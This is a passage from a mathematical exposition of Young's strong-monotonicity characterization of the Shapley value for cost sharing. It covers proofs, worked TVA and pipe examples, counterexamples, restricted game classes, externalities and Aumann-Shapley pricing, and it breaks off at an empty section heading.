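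In the 1982 working paper, Young defined symmetry as the requirement that renaming the users does not affect what anyone pays. The proof needs only the implication that interchangeable users pay the same, which holds because swapping their names doesn't change the cost game.

### Two pipes

Suppose pipe A costs 12 and serves users 1 and 2, and pipe B costs 6 and serves users 1 and 3. A group needs a pipe if any of its members uses it.

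| Group served | Cost with both pipes | Cost if only pipe A existed | Cost if only pipe B existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| User 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| User 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Users 1 and 2 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Users 1 and 3 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Users 2 and 3 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| All three | 18 | 12 | 6 |

User 2 adds 12 to the cost when joining an empty group or user 3 alone, and adds nothing when joining a group that includes user 1. These amounts are the same whether or not pipe B exists. Strong monotonicity implies marginality, so any efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic rule charges user 2 the same in both cases. It is therefore enough to find user 2's charge when there is only pipe A.

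With only pipe A, user 3 adds no cost to any group. If there were no pipes, no user would add any cost. The three users would be interchangeable and the total would be zero, so each would pay zero. User 3's marginal costs are the same in both cases, so user 3 also pays zero with only pipe A. Users 1 and 2 are interchangeable in that case and split the 12 equally, so user 2 pays 6.

The same argument with pipe A removed instead shows that user 3 pays 3. User 1 uses both pipes, so removing either would change user 1's marginal costs. But the charges must add up to 18, so user 1 pays the remaining 9. The Shapley formula gives the same three charges.

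The argument determines the cost shares in one real cost game by comparing it with three hypothetical ones, and it works only because the rule must assign shares in all of them.

### The proof

Most cost games don't come as a list of pipes, so the general proof needs another way to take a game apart. For each group R, define a term d(R). For a single user, the term is the stand-alone cost. For a larger group, it is c(R) minus the terms of all the smaller groups inside R. The cost of any group S is then the sum of the terms of all the groups inside it, including S itself:

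c(S) = Σ d(R), where the sum runs over all non-empty groups R contained in S.

The terms for the TVA, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| Group R | Term d(R) |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 163,520 |
| Flood control | 140,826 |
| Power | 250,096 |
| Navigation and flood control | −2,739 |
| Navigation and power | −34,795 |
| Flood control and power | −23,552 |
| All three | −80,772 |

Here every term for more than one purpose is a discount. The last term is the part of the saving that arises only when the dam serves all three purposes. A primitive game has a single term, equal to 1, so every cost game is a sum of multiples of primitive games.

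The marginal cost of adding user i to a group S is c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S). The terms of groups without i appear in both costs and cancel, which leaves the terms of groups that contain i and otherwise only members of S. A user's marginal costs therefore depend only on the terms that include that user.

The Shapley value has a simple form in this notation. Each term is split equally among the members of its group:

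xᵢ = Σ d(R)/|R|, where the sum runs over all groups R that include i.

The Shapley value splits each term equally among the members of its group, because a term takes effect when the last member joins, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last. Navigation's charge, for example, is 163,520 − 2,739/2 − 34,795/2 − 80,772/3 = 117,829.

As in the pipe example, any efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies marginality has two properties. If every cost is zero, each user pays nothing, because all users are interchangeable and their shares sum to zero. A dummy user pays nothing in any game, because its marginal costs are the same as in the game where every cost is zero.

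The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of non-zero terms. Casajus and Kohl (2012) give a compact version in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*. With no terms, every cost is zero, and both the rule and the Shapley value charge everyone zero. Suppose the rule agrees with the Shapley value in every game with at most k terms, and take a game with k + 1 terms.

The first case is a user i who is missing from at least one of these terms. Deleting every term that leaves i out does not change i's marginal costs, so by marginality it does not change i's charge either. The new game has at most k terms, so i pays its Shapley value there. That is also i's Shapley value in the original game, since both games have the same terms that include i.

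This leaves the users who belong to every term, as user 1 did in the two-pipe example. If there is only one, by efficiency that user pays the rest of the total cost. If there are several, any two of them are interchangeable, because when just one of the two joins a group containing neither, the group still lacks at least one member of each term and its cost is zero. By symmetry they all pay the same amount, and by efficiency they together pay the rest of the total cost. The Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and efficiency, and it charges the other users the same amounts as the rule does, so the two must agree here too.

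For the TVA, no purpose belongs to all seven terms, so the proof finds each charge by deleting terms. Navigation's charge depends only on the four terms that include navigation, so the other three can be deleted. Finding the other two purposes' charges in that four-term game means deleting more terms, until only the term for all three purposes is left. The table starts with that one-term game and works back up to all seven terms.

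| Terms kept | Total | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | −80,772 | −26,924 | −26,924 | −26,924 |
| All three; navigation and flood control | −83,511 | −28,293.5 | −28,293.5 | −26,924 |
| All three; navigation and power | −115,567 | −44,321.5 | −26,924 | −44,321.5 |
| Every term that includes navigation | 45,214 | 117,829 | −28,293.5 | −44,321.5 |

In the bottom row, flood control's figure comes from the row that keeps both of its terms with navigation, and power's figure comes from the row that keeps both of power's terms. Navigation pays the remaining 117,829, as in the original game. The negative charges arise because the other two purposes cause no cost in these imaginary games and only bring discounts.

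Young chooses the imaginary games more carefully in his own proof. He starts from a game that treats all users alike, rather than from nothing, and puts their differences into the remaining terms. In costs, the TVA game becomes a uniform scheme plus four surcharges. The uniform scheme charges 140,826 for each purpose, less 34,795 for each pair served and a further 80,772 when all three take part. The surcharges are 22,694 for navigation, 109,270 for power, 32,056 for serving navigation with flood control and 11,243 for serving flood control with power.

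The uniform scheme costs 237,321 in total, or 79,107 per purpose. Navigation pays that plus its own surcharge and half of the one it shares with flood control, which again comes to 117,829. Deleting a surcharge never makes serving two separate groups together more expensive than serving them apart, unless it already was. Young's proof therefore stays within the class of games in which cooperation never costs extra. These are the games that matter most for joint projects, and a planner may not care what a rule does in any others.

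### Marginality is enough

The proof never compares a higher marginal cost with a lower one. As Young observed, it needs only marginality, the assumption that a user's charge depends only on that user's own marginal costs. The theorem therefore remains true if marginality replaces strong monotonicity. Basteck and Huettner point out that marginality is equivalent to requiring that a user's charge depend only on the terms that include that user, which is why the proof can delete the other terms.

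This is why the two conditions are equivalent among efficient and symmetric rules. *Individual contribution and just compensation* (2009) applies the same principle to production. If a factor's share of output depends only on its own contribution, symmetry and efficiency again leave only the Shapley value.

*Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value* (de Clippel and Serrano, 2007) argues that Young's theorem clears up a puzzle in Shapley's original result. Shapley's axioms don't refer to marginal contributions, yet the only rule that satisfies them is an average of marginal contributions. Young showed that one can start from marginal contributions and get the same rule. His theorem is therefore only as persuasive as marginality, and no proof can settle whether it is fair for people to pay only for the costs they add.

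### A second proof

Pintér (2018), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, proves the theorem by changing the other users, step by step, until everyone is interchangeable, while keeping one user's marginal costs the same at each step. This avoids breaking the game into terms.

With two users, the proof takes one step. After town A repaired its pipes and town B doubled in size, serving A alone cost 8, and serving A as well as B cost 4 more than serving B alone. If we replace B with a twin of A, each twin costs 8 alone and the two together cost 8 + 4 = 12. The twins are interchangeable, so each pays 6. A's marginal costs are the same in both cases, so by strong monotonicity A also pays 6 with the real B.

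Pintér's example has three players who share a gain. The table shows his games v, w and z, and a fourth game, w′, which his method produces for player 3.

| Group | v | w | w′ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Player 1's share | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
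| Player 2's share | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 3's share | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

No two players are interchangeable in v. In w, players 1 and 2 are interchangeable, and player 2 contributes the same amount to each group as in v: nothing alone, 3 to player 1, 2 to player 3, and 2 to players 1 and 3 together. In z, all three players are interchangeable, and player 3 contributes the same amount to each group as in w.

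We find the shares by working backwards from z, where everyone gets 1. Player 3 contributes the same in w as in z, so player 3 gets 1 in w, and players 1 and 2 split the remaining 3 equally, getting 1.5 each. Player 2 contributes the same in v as in w, so player 2 gets 1.5 in v. The chain from v through w′ to z gives player 3 a share of 0.5 in v. By efficiency, player 1 gets the remaining 1.

The general step works in any game. Suppose the members of some group T are already interchangeable and user k is to join them. In the new game, the first member of the enlarged group to join a set of outsiders adds the cost that k would add to those outsiders in the original game. The second adds what k would add to the same outsiders and one member of T, and so on. Any member of T will do, because they are interchangeable. For a given set of outsiders, the cost then depends only on how many members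 of the enlarged group take part, so they are all interchangeable, and k's marginal costs are the same as before. The costs of groups made up only of outsiders can be chosen freely.

Repeating this step eventually produces a game in which every user is interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give everyone an equal share. As we work back from that game, a separate chain determines the charge of each user outside the interchangeable group, and the users inside it split the rest equally. At the start of the chain, the group has only one member, who pays whatever remains.

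I find this proof more revealing about symmetry than the induction, which uses symmetry only for the users left at the end. 

Pintér's own reason for it was practical. The theorem has to be checked again for each narrower class of games, and he notes that on some classes one method of proof works and the others fail.

### Why each condition is necessary

The theorem needs all three conditions, because for each one there is a rule that breaks it and satisfies the other two. The two pipes provide an example of each such rule.

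| Rule | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Total | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable costs only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Efficiency |
| Fixed joining order 1, 2, 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 | Symmetry |
| Equal division | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | Strong monotonicity |
| Shapley value | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 | None |

Charging each user only their separable cost is strongly monotonic and treats interchangeable users alike. But any two of the three users already need both pipes, so adding the third doesn't raise the total cost, and no user is charged anything.

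A fixed joining order breaks symmetry. If only pipe A exists, users 1 and 2 are interchangeable, yet user 1 pays 12 and user 2 pays nothing. Casajus and Kohl use a less extreme rule, a weighted Shapley value, which splits each term in proportion to fixed weights instead of equally. If navigation had twice the weight of each of the other purposes, it would pay 98,111 for the TVA dam instead of 117,829, because it would get a larger share of every discount.

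Equal division is efficient and symmetric, but it can change a user's charge when that user's marginal costs stay the same. Removing pipe B lowers the total cost from 18 to 12 and user 2's charge from 6 to 4, although user 2's marginal costs don't change.

### Additivity as a consequence

Young's conditions don't include additivity, but the only rule that satisfies them, the Shapley value, is additive. When two cost games are added together, each user's marginal costs add too. The Shapley value multiplies marginal costs by weights that are the same in every game, so the charges also add. For the same reason, doubling every cost doubles every charge.

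The two pipes show where additivity comes from. Under Shapley's axioms, each pipe is a separate game whose two users each pay half, and additivity gives user 1 a charge of 6 + 3 = 9. Young instead charges user 1 the 9 that the other two users leave unpaid, without adding charges from different games. This equals 6 + 3 only because efficiency holds in all of these games.

Young wrote that marginality seems only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom. Marginality alone does not imply the dummy axiom, since a flat fee of 5 for every user in every game satisfies marginality but charges dummies. Combined with efficiency and symmetry, however, marginality implies much more than the dummy axiom does. If the dummy axiom replaced marginality, the nucleolus would be allowed along with the Shapley value, because it is efficient and symmetric and charges dummies nothing.

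The theorem does not assume additivity, but its conditions imply it. A case in which additivity gives an unfair result would therefore be evidence against those conditions. Few people would give up efficiency or symmetry, so most would doubt marginality. The nucleolus is efficient and symmetric but not additive, so it must violate marginality. This means there are two cost games in which some user adds exactly the same costs but the nucleolus charges that user different amounts.

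## When does the uniqueness result fail or change?

Strong monotonicity compares a user's charges in two cost games, so what it rules out depends on which games the rule has to handle. If the TVA game were the only one possible, there would be no other game to compare it with, and the axiom would exclude nothing. Symmetry would exclude nothing either, because no two of the game's three purposes are interchangeable. Every division of the 412,584 would therefore satisfy Young's conditions, even one that charged the whole amount to flood control.

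The theorem holds even on a fairly small class of games built from a single one. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, takes one game, adds the games in which only the members of some group cause any cost, and includes all sums and differences of these. As Pintér reports the result, the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic rule on this class. This is probably because the class contains all the games that the proof creates by deleting terms. In the TVA example, we can take the game in which only navigation and flood control cause costs and subtract the two games in which only one of them does, which leaves their shared term, −2,739. Similar subtractions isolate every other term.

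The uniqueness proof uses some games that could never arise, such as one in which a dam for three purposes costs −80,772. If a rule has to handle only realistic games, the theorem needs a proof that uses only those games.

### Narrower classes of games

Young's proof uses only games in which cooperation never costs extra. Khmelnitskaya (2003), in *Shapley value for constant-sum games*, proved the uniqueness result for games in which the cost of any group plus the cost of everyone else equals the cost of serving everyone together. The TVA game is not of this kind, since navigation alone and a separate dam for the other two purposes would cost 530,890 in total, more than one dam for all three.

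Pintér's proof makes the users interchangeable one at a time, so the theorem holds in any class that contains every game the proof constructs along the way. This is guaranteed if, for any game in the class, any group of interchangeable users in it and any user k outside that group, the class also contains a game in which k has the same marginal costs as before but is interchangeable with the members of the group.

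Convex games pass this test, and so do concave games, which are the submodular cost games such as the TVA's. It also holds for monotone games, in which serving more users never costs less, and additive games, in which a group's cost is the sum of its members' separate costs. For monotone and convex games, Pintér gives groups made up only of outsiders high costs that rise steeply with group size, so that they outweigh any irregularity elsewhere.

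The result for monotone games covers some practical network problems, such as shortest path games. In these games, companies own the towns through which a good can travel, and a group of companies earns the value of a delivery minus the cost of the cheapest route it owns. *The Shapley value for shortest path games* (Pintér and Radványi, 2011) uses an earlier proof that these games are exactly the monotone games, so Young's theorem applies to them.

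The class that Young covered fails Pintér's test. The table converts Pintér's example from gains to costs by subtracting his gains from 60 per user. Users 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, and user 4 differs from them only in having a lower cost alone.

| Number of users served | Cost without user 4 | Cost with user 4 | Cost if all four were like user 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Two | 69 | 69 | 59 |
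| Three | 118 | 118 | 108 |
| Four | – | 137 | 127 |

User 4 adds 50, 9, 49 or 19 to the cost when 0, 1, 2 or 3 others have already joined. A game with four such users must have the costs in the last column. In the original game, all four users together cost 137, less than the 138 for two separate pairs. In the last column, all four cost 127, more than the 118 for two pairs, so the game lies outside the class.

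The theorem still holds on this class, because Young's proof starts from a uniform scheme and adds surcharges. Here the uniform scheme costs 67 for all four users, and user 4 shares a surcharge of 10 with each of the others. User 4 pays 67/4 + 3 × 5 = 31.75, which is the average of 50, 9, 49 and 19. If a class fails Pintér's test, his method doesn't work there, but the theorem may still hold.

The theorem is false on some classes of games. Van den Brink and Pintér (2012), in *On Axiomatizations of the Shapley Value for Assignment Games*, studied markets in which each buyer wants one good, each seller owns one, and gains come only from trades between them. Suppose one seller has a good worth 1 to buyer 1 and 2 to buyer 2. The Shapley value gives the buyers 1/6 and 2/3 and the seller 7/6. Another rule also satisfies the theorem's axioms. It averages each player's marginal contribution over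 the orders in which all buyers join before all sellers, does the same for the orders with sellers first, and takes the mean of the two results. This gives the buyers 1/4 and 3/4 and the seller 1.

This second rule is also efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic on assignment games. It would violate symmetry on a wider class of games, but in an assignment game a buyer and a seller are interchangeable only if neither could gain from trading with anyone else, and then the rule gives each half of their joint gain. The usual proof fails because buyers cannot trade with each other, so both buyers and the seller are interchangeable only in the game where no pair can gain from trading.

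Young's conditions can also still single out the Shapley value on a restricted class of games where Shapley's original axioms allow other rules. *One More Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (2007) considers one such class, which in terms of costs consists of the games whose cost per head is lowest when everyone takes part. Such a game can contain a dummy user only if the game's total cost is zero. Equal division then charges the dummy nothing too, so the dummy condition no longer excludes it.

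### Rules that treat users differently

If symmetry is dropped, many rules satisfy efficiency and strong monotonicity. One charges each user its Shapley value, but adds 1,000 for navigation and subtracts 1,000 for power in every game. The dummy condition excludes fixed transfers like these, but it allows random-order rules, which assign a fixed probability to each order of joining and charge each user its expected marginal cost. The Shapley value is the random-order rule that makes every order equally likely, and the table compares it with three others for the TVA data.

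| Rule | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 117,829 | 100,756.5 | 193,998.5 |
| Weighted Shapley value, navigation counting double | 98,111 | 107,944 | 206,529 |
| Owen value, navigation and flood control as a bloc | 124,560 | 107,487.5 | 180,536.5 |
| Two opposite orders, equally likely | 104,367 | 127,680.5 | 180,536.5 |

In the second row, the weights set the probability of joining last, which is 1/2 for navigation and 1/4 for each of the others. The weights also set the probabilities for which of the remaining two joins second. The third row gives equal probability to the four orders in which navigation and flood control arrive consecutively. The last row uses only the order navigation, flood control, power and the reverse order.

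All these rules are strongly monotonic, for the same reason as the Shapley value. Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, proves conversely that with three or more users, every rule that satisfies efficiency, marginality, coalitional monotonicity and the dummy condition is a random-order rule. She excluded the two-user case because a rule that charges user 1 the smaller of user 1's two marginal costs, and user 2 the larger of user 2's, meets all the conditions, but the order it uses depends on whether cooperation saves money.

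The same construction works with three users, so the theorem needs a further condition. One such rule uses the Shapley value when the term for all three users, d(N), is positive or zero, and the Owen value with users 1 and 2 as a bloc when it is negative. The two values differ only in how they split d(N). The Shapley value assigns a third to each user, while the Owen value assigns a quarter each to users 1 and 2 and half to user 3.

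Each user's own marginal costs are enough to calculate d(N). For navigation, it is the cost of joining both others, minus the costs of joining each of them alone, plus the cost of joining nobody: 45,214 − 160,781 − 128,725 + 163,520 = −80,772. Each charge therefore depends only on that user's marginal costs, and it never falls when one of them rises. The rule is efficient and charges dummies nothing, but it isn't additive, so it cannot be a random-order rule. Khmelnitskaya's proof misses such rules because it allows combinations of users' marginal costs that no single cost game can produce.

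Besner's *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values, random order values* (2019) adds a condition that excludes this kind of switching. It applies to dependent users, meaning two users neither of whom adds any cost unless the other is present. If the term for a group containing both changes, their charges must change in a fixed ratio, whatever the size or sign of the change. According to his theorem, the random-order rules are exactly the efficient and strongly monotonic rules that meet this condition and charge nothing when every cost is zero.

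Mutual dependence, a stronger condition that Besner credits to Nowak and Radzik (1995), leaves only the weighted Shapley values. It requires the ratio of two dependent users' charges to be the same in every game in which they are dependent. Nowak and Radzik combined it with efficiency, marginality and the requirement that no charge be negative when serving more users never costs less. Besner shows that strong monotonicity can replace both marginality and the requirement about negative charges.

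The two opposite orders in the table violate mutual dependence. Flood control would pay half of a cost that arises only when it and power both take part, because it joins after power in one of the two orders. But it would pay nothing towards a cost that arises only when all three take part, because it never joins last.

When users already belong to blocs, planners can also keep a limited form of symmetry, which requires equal treatment of interchangeable members within a bloc and of interchangeable blocs. *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom* (Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya, 2005) shows that the Owen value is the only rule that satisfies these two requirements together with efficiency and marginality.

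Current work on machine learning uses asymmetric rules to credit the data that improve a model. If one supplier copies another's data, the Shapley value gives them equal credit, because either one is enough. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines weights with precedence constraints, which exclude any order in which a copy comes before its original. The original then gets all the credit for what both contain. When all weights are equal, every permitted order is equally likely.

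Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, make violations of precedence less likely rather than impossible, because priorities can conflict, as when people prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers applied the method to groups of language models, using preference data from the website Chatbot Arena, and found that the credit each model received depended substantially on the balance between these pairwise priorities and the individual weights.

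Both rules assign probabilities to orders independently of the gains being divided, so both are strongly monotonic. The axiom therefore provides no basis for choosing between them or deciding who deserves priority.

### When splitting up is cheaper

Efficiency requires the charges to cover the cost of serving everyone together, even if separate facilities would be cheaper. *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* (Béal, Casajus and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which users 1, 2 and 3 need 1, 2 and 3 units of output, and a plant producing q units costs 0.15q² + 2q + 2. One plant for all three costs 19.4. A plant for users 1 and 2 and another for user 3 cost 9.35 each, or 18.7 in total, so collecting 19.4 seems unreasonable.

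Béal and colleagues therefore replace efficiency with cohesive efficiency, which requires the charges to add up to the total cost of the cheapest way to divide the users into groups. They prove that with three or more users, no rule satisfies both this condition and strong monotonicity. The proof doesn't use symmetry, so dropping that axiom doesn't avoid the impossibility.

The table restates their proof using costs for three users. Serving a user alone costs 10, and serving all three in one facility adds a penalty of 1. Some pairs of users get a discount of 1 when the same facility serves both.

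| Group served by one facility | No discounts | Discount for users 1 and 2 | Discounts for users 1 and 2 and for users 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single user | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Users 1 and 2 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Users 1 and 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Users 2 and 3 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| All three | 31 | 30 | 29 |
| Cheapest total | 30 | 29 | 29 |

Moving from the third column to the fourth leaves user 1's marginal costs unchanged and lowers some of the other two users' marginal costs. Under strong monotonicity, user 1 pays the same and the others pay no more. The lowest total cost is 29 in both games, so no charge can change. By the same reasoning, the charges in the fourth column equal those in a game where only users 2 and 3 have a discount. The three games with a single discount therefore have the same charges.

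The discount for users 1 and 2 doesn't affect user 3's marginal costs, so user 3 pays the same with or without it. Likewise, user 1 pays the same with or without the discount for users 2 and 3, and user 2 pays the same with or without the discount for users 1 and 3. Since the charges are identical in all three single-discount games, every user must pay the same with a single discount as with none. This is impossible, because the charges must add up to 29 with a single discount and 30 with none.

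The conflict disappears if planners count separate facilities as one way of serving a group, as in the TVA cost game. The cost of serving all three users then becomes 29 in the third and fourth columns. User 1's marginal cost of joining the other two rises from 9 to 10 between those columns, so strong monotonicity no longer requires user 1's charge to stay the same. Cohesive efficiency becomes ordinary efficiency, and Young's theorem applies.

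Applying the Shapley value to these corrected costs raises user 1's charge from 9.50 to 9.83, because user 2 now has another possible partner. In the three-plant example, this rule charges the users 3.33, 6.23 and 9.13. Béal and colleagues characterise it by cohesive efficiency and balanced contributions. Balanced contributions requires that, for any two users, each one's leaving changes the other's charge by the same amount.

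### When costs depend on outsiders

A cost game assigns each group a single cost, whatever everyone else does. A single cost isn't enough when there are externalities. For example, a town's pumping costs may depend on whether its neighbours share a reservoir or each drain the same aquifer. Marginal cost then has no single definition, because when a user leaves a group, the cost of that group depends on which other group, if any, the user joins.

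De Clippel and Serrano extend Young's theorem to games with externalities. In one of their examples, three players share a gain. Any two of them can produce a public good, and the third player benefits for free.

| Players cooperating | Gain |
|---|---|
| All three | 24 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 12 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 13 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 14 |
| One player, while the other two cooperate | 9 |
| One player, while nobody cooperates | 0 |

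When player 1 leaves player 2, player 2 is left with 0 if player 1 stays alone and 9 if player 1 joins player 3. Player 1's contribution to the pair is therefore 12 in the first case and 3 in the second.

Weak marginality allows a player's share to depend on both numbers and on all others of this kind. Many rules satisfy it together with efficiency and symmetry, including some that are not additive. For example, with three players, a rule can pay each player any function of that player's gain when the other two cooperate, and take half of this payment from each of the others.

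These rules agree in the example because each player gains the same 9 from the others' cooperation, so the payments cancel. De Clippel and Serrano prove that the three conditions determine the shares whenever the externalities are the same for everyone in this sense. The game is the sum of a part that treats the players alike, which gives each player 8, and an ordinary game in which players 1 and 3 together gain 1 and players 2 and 3 together gain 2. The Shapley value of the ordinary game is −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the shares are 7.5, 8 and 8.5.

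If only player 1 could benefit from the others' cooperation, the payments would no longer cancel out. De Clippel and Serrano strengthen weak marginality to a monotonicity condition, under which a player's share cannot fall if none of these contributions falls. This condition limits the shares but doesn't determine them. Their formula for three players gives player 1 between 7.5 and 10.5, player 2 between 6.5 and 8, and player 3 between 7 and 8.5.

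A strong version of marginality restores uniqueness. Under it, a player's contribution is only what a group loses when the player leaves and stays alone, excluding any further effect of the player joining someone else. The only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it is the Shapley value of the game in which all outsiders act separately. This rule gives shares of 7.5, 8 and 8.5 even if only player 1 can benefit for free.

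This rule ignores the 9 that player 1 gains while players 2 and 3 cooperate, although strong marginality alone would let player 1's share depend on it. The 9 doesn't affect the contributions of players 2 and 3, so their shares can't depend on it. The total of 24 doesn't depend on it either, so by efficiency neither can player 1's share. De Clippel and Serrano treat the result as a reference point, not a complete solution, since a rule for problems with externalities should presumably take some account of them.

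Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge (2018), in *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games*, describe a family of intermediate definitions of a player's contribution. Each definition assigns probabilities to the groups that a departing player might join and averages the player's contribution over them. They report a theorem by Fujinaka that exactly one rule satisfies Young's conditions for each set of probabilities, and they prove that Shapley's original axioms lead to the same rule. The axioms don't determine the probabilities, so two planners who both accept strong monotonicity can still disagree about the charges if they have different expectations about which group a departing user will join.

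## Does the axiom reward people who cut costs?

Young's main argument for strong monotonicity is that other rules can penalise efficiency. His 1982 working paper proves the theorem without mentioning incentives. The argument appears in his 1985 book, where the users are a firm's divisions and the cost they share is the firm's overhead.

In 1962, Martin Shubik suggested that firms could use Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions. Revisiting that proposal in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984), he lists decisions that a good allocation could help with, such as whether to close a department, drop a product line or make a major investment. He also describes how oil companies instead used allocations to minimise tax across many countries. As a result, even an incompetent manager in Venezuela could hardly avoid reporting enormous profits, while a competent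 one in Britain had a duty to report losses.

Young assumes each manager wants their division to look profitable, perhaps because a bonus depends on it. A manager partly controls the costs of the groups that include their division. Other managers may be cutting costs or wasting money at the same time, so the firm's total cost is a poor guide to any one manager's performance. Young looks instead at the division's marginal cost to each group. If none of these marginal costs rises but the division's charge does, he says the rule has perverse incentives and will "reward inefficiency and sloth".

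In the Skåne example, if unit K found a way to remove the 4 million crown overrun, the nucleolus would raise K's charge by 0.49 million crowns and lower everyone else's.

Coalitional monotonicity is enough to prevent that penalty, however. When one manager acts alone, costs change only for groups that include the manager's division, and under coalitional monotonicity a cut in those costs cannot raise the division's charge. Strong monotonicity adds protection only when other managers' costs change too, as in the example of the two towns, where equal division raised town A's charge from 8 to 12 because town B had doubled in size.

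Even under equal division, A has not lost by repairing its pipes. Without the repairs, serving both towns would have cost 26 instead of 24, and A would have paid 13. A manager deciding whether to make such a saving should compare the charges with and without it, and both equal division and the Shapley value favour making it. The stronger axiom matters if head office judges managers by how their charges change from year to year, because under equal division an efficient manager could look worse because of something another manager did. This fits the recommendation in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young 1985) to use the Shapley value for dividing costs when the cost game itself keeps changing.

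### Prices for divisible products

Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, extends the argument to firms whose products come in divisible quantities, such as litres of fuel. Let F(q₁, …, qₙ) be the cost of producing q₁ of product 1, q₂ of product 2 and so on, with F = 0 when the firm produces nothing. For a planned output q*, a pricing method must choose unit prices p₁, …, pₙ that recover the cost exactly:

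p₁q₁* + … + pₙqₙ* = F(q*).

The marginal cost of product i is now the partial derivative ∂F/∂qᵢ, the rate at which the cost rises with qᵢ when the other quantities stay fixed. A method is strongly monotonic if, whenever

∂F/∂qᵢ ≤ ∂G/∂qᵢ at every output q,

the price of product i is no higher under F than under G, whatever output the firm plans.

Young proved that only one symmetric method satisfies this condition. Its prices take their name from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, who studied games with a continuum of tiny players:

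pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(tq*)/∂qᵢ dt.

Here t runs from 0 to 1 as output grows from nothing to q*, with the products in fixed proportions. Each product's price is its marginal cost averaged along that path. By the chain rule, the total cost rises along the path at the rate Σ qᵢ* ∂F/∂qᵢ, so the prices recover the whole cost.

For example, suppose the cost function is F = q₁ + q₁q₂ and the firm plans to make 2 units of product 1 and 4 of product 2, at a cost of 2 + 8 = 10. The marginal costs are 1 + q₂ for product 1 and q₁ for product 2. Along the path q₁ = 2t and q₂ = 4t, with t going from 0 to 1, they are 1 + 4t and 2t, which average 3 and 1. Charging these averages as prices brings in 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10, which equals the cost. Prices equal to marginal cost at the planned output would be 5 and 2, bringing in 18.

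If the manager of product 1 halves the cost that the product causes on its own, F becomes 0.5q₁ + q₁q₂. The price of product 1 falls to 2.5 and the price of product 2 stays at 1, so product 1 gets the whole saving of 1. But if the manager of product 2 halves the joint cost, F becomes q₁ + 0.5q₁q₂ and the prices fall to 2 and 0.5. The firm saves 4, and each product gets 2 of it, even though only product 2's manager cut the cost.

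### Products in whole units

The path is straight because, when output consists of many tiny units that join in random order, the units that have already joined nearly always contain the products in about the planned proportions. When products come in whole units, one can apply the Shapley value with each unit as a separate user. Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, defines the method this way and charges each buyer for the units they take. In the example, the charge for a unit of product 1 is its own cost of 1 plus half of the 1 that it shares with each of the four units of product 2, which again makes 3. The two versions don't always agree. If F = q₁²q₂ and the firm makes one unit of each product, the divisible version charges 2/3 for product 1 and 1/3 for product 2, while the whole-unit version charges 1/2 for each.

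For whole units, strong monotonicity and equal treatment of interchangeable buyers do not single out this method. The Shapley value with each buyer, and all the units they want, treated as one user also satisfies both. Suppose three departments each need one unit of the same service, and one, two and three units cost 1, 8 and 27 in total. Each department pays 9. If two of them merge, the Shapley value with buyers as users charges the merged department (8 + 26)/2 = 17, which is 1 less than the two paid separately, and charges the other department 10. If units are the users, the merger does not change what the departments pay in total or how it is split.

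Sprumont (2004), in *Aumann-Shapley Pricing*, uses a condition called no merging or splitting, under which buyers never profit from merging or splitting. Only the whole-unit Aumann-Shapley method satisfies this condition together with additivity and the dummy condition. Albizuri, Díez and Sarachu (2014), in *Monotonicity and the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing method in the discrete case*, derive the same method from monotonicity and no merging or splitting. As in Young's theorem, monotonicity replaces additivity and the dummy condition.

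The buyer-based rule is strongly monotonic and ignores names, so with divisible products Young's symmetry condition presumably has to exclude it too. Haimanko's *Cost sharing* (2001) states a suitable requirement, called consistency, under which products must have the same unit price if they affect the cost only through their combined quantity, like one paint sold in different tins. The buyer-based rule violates this in the example, where the merged department pays 8.5 per unit and the other pays 10.

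Both the formula and Young's theorem assume that F is smooth, but the cost of the cheapest combination of inputs usually has kinks. For instance, if the cost is the larger of q₁ and q₂ and the firm makes equal amounts of both, the whole path lies on a kink, where the marginal cost of product 1 is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Haimanko extends the prices to two classes of such functions by averaging marginal costs over random directions around the path, and proves that no other method satisfies his five axioms on those classes. Because additivity is one of the five, his result doesn't extend Young's theorem.

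The theory also assumes that producing nothing costs nothing, which is more awkward for a theory about overhead because a head office costs money even when the factories are idle. *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* handles fixed costs by changing the axioms slightly, which leads to a different pricing mechanism for them.

### How much of a saving the manager keeps

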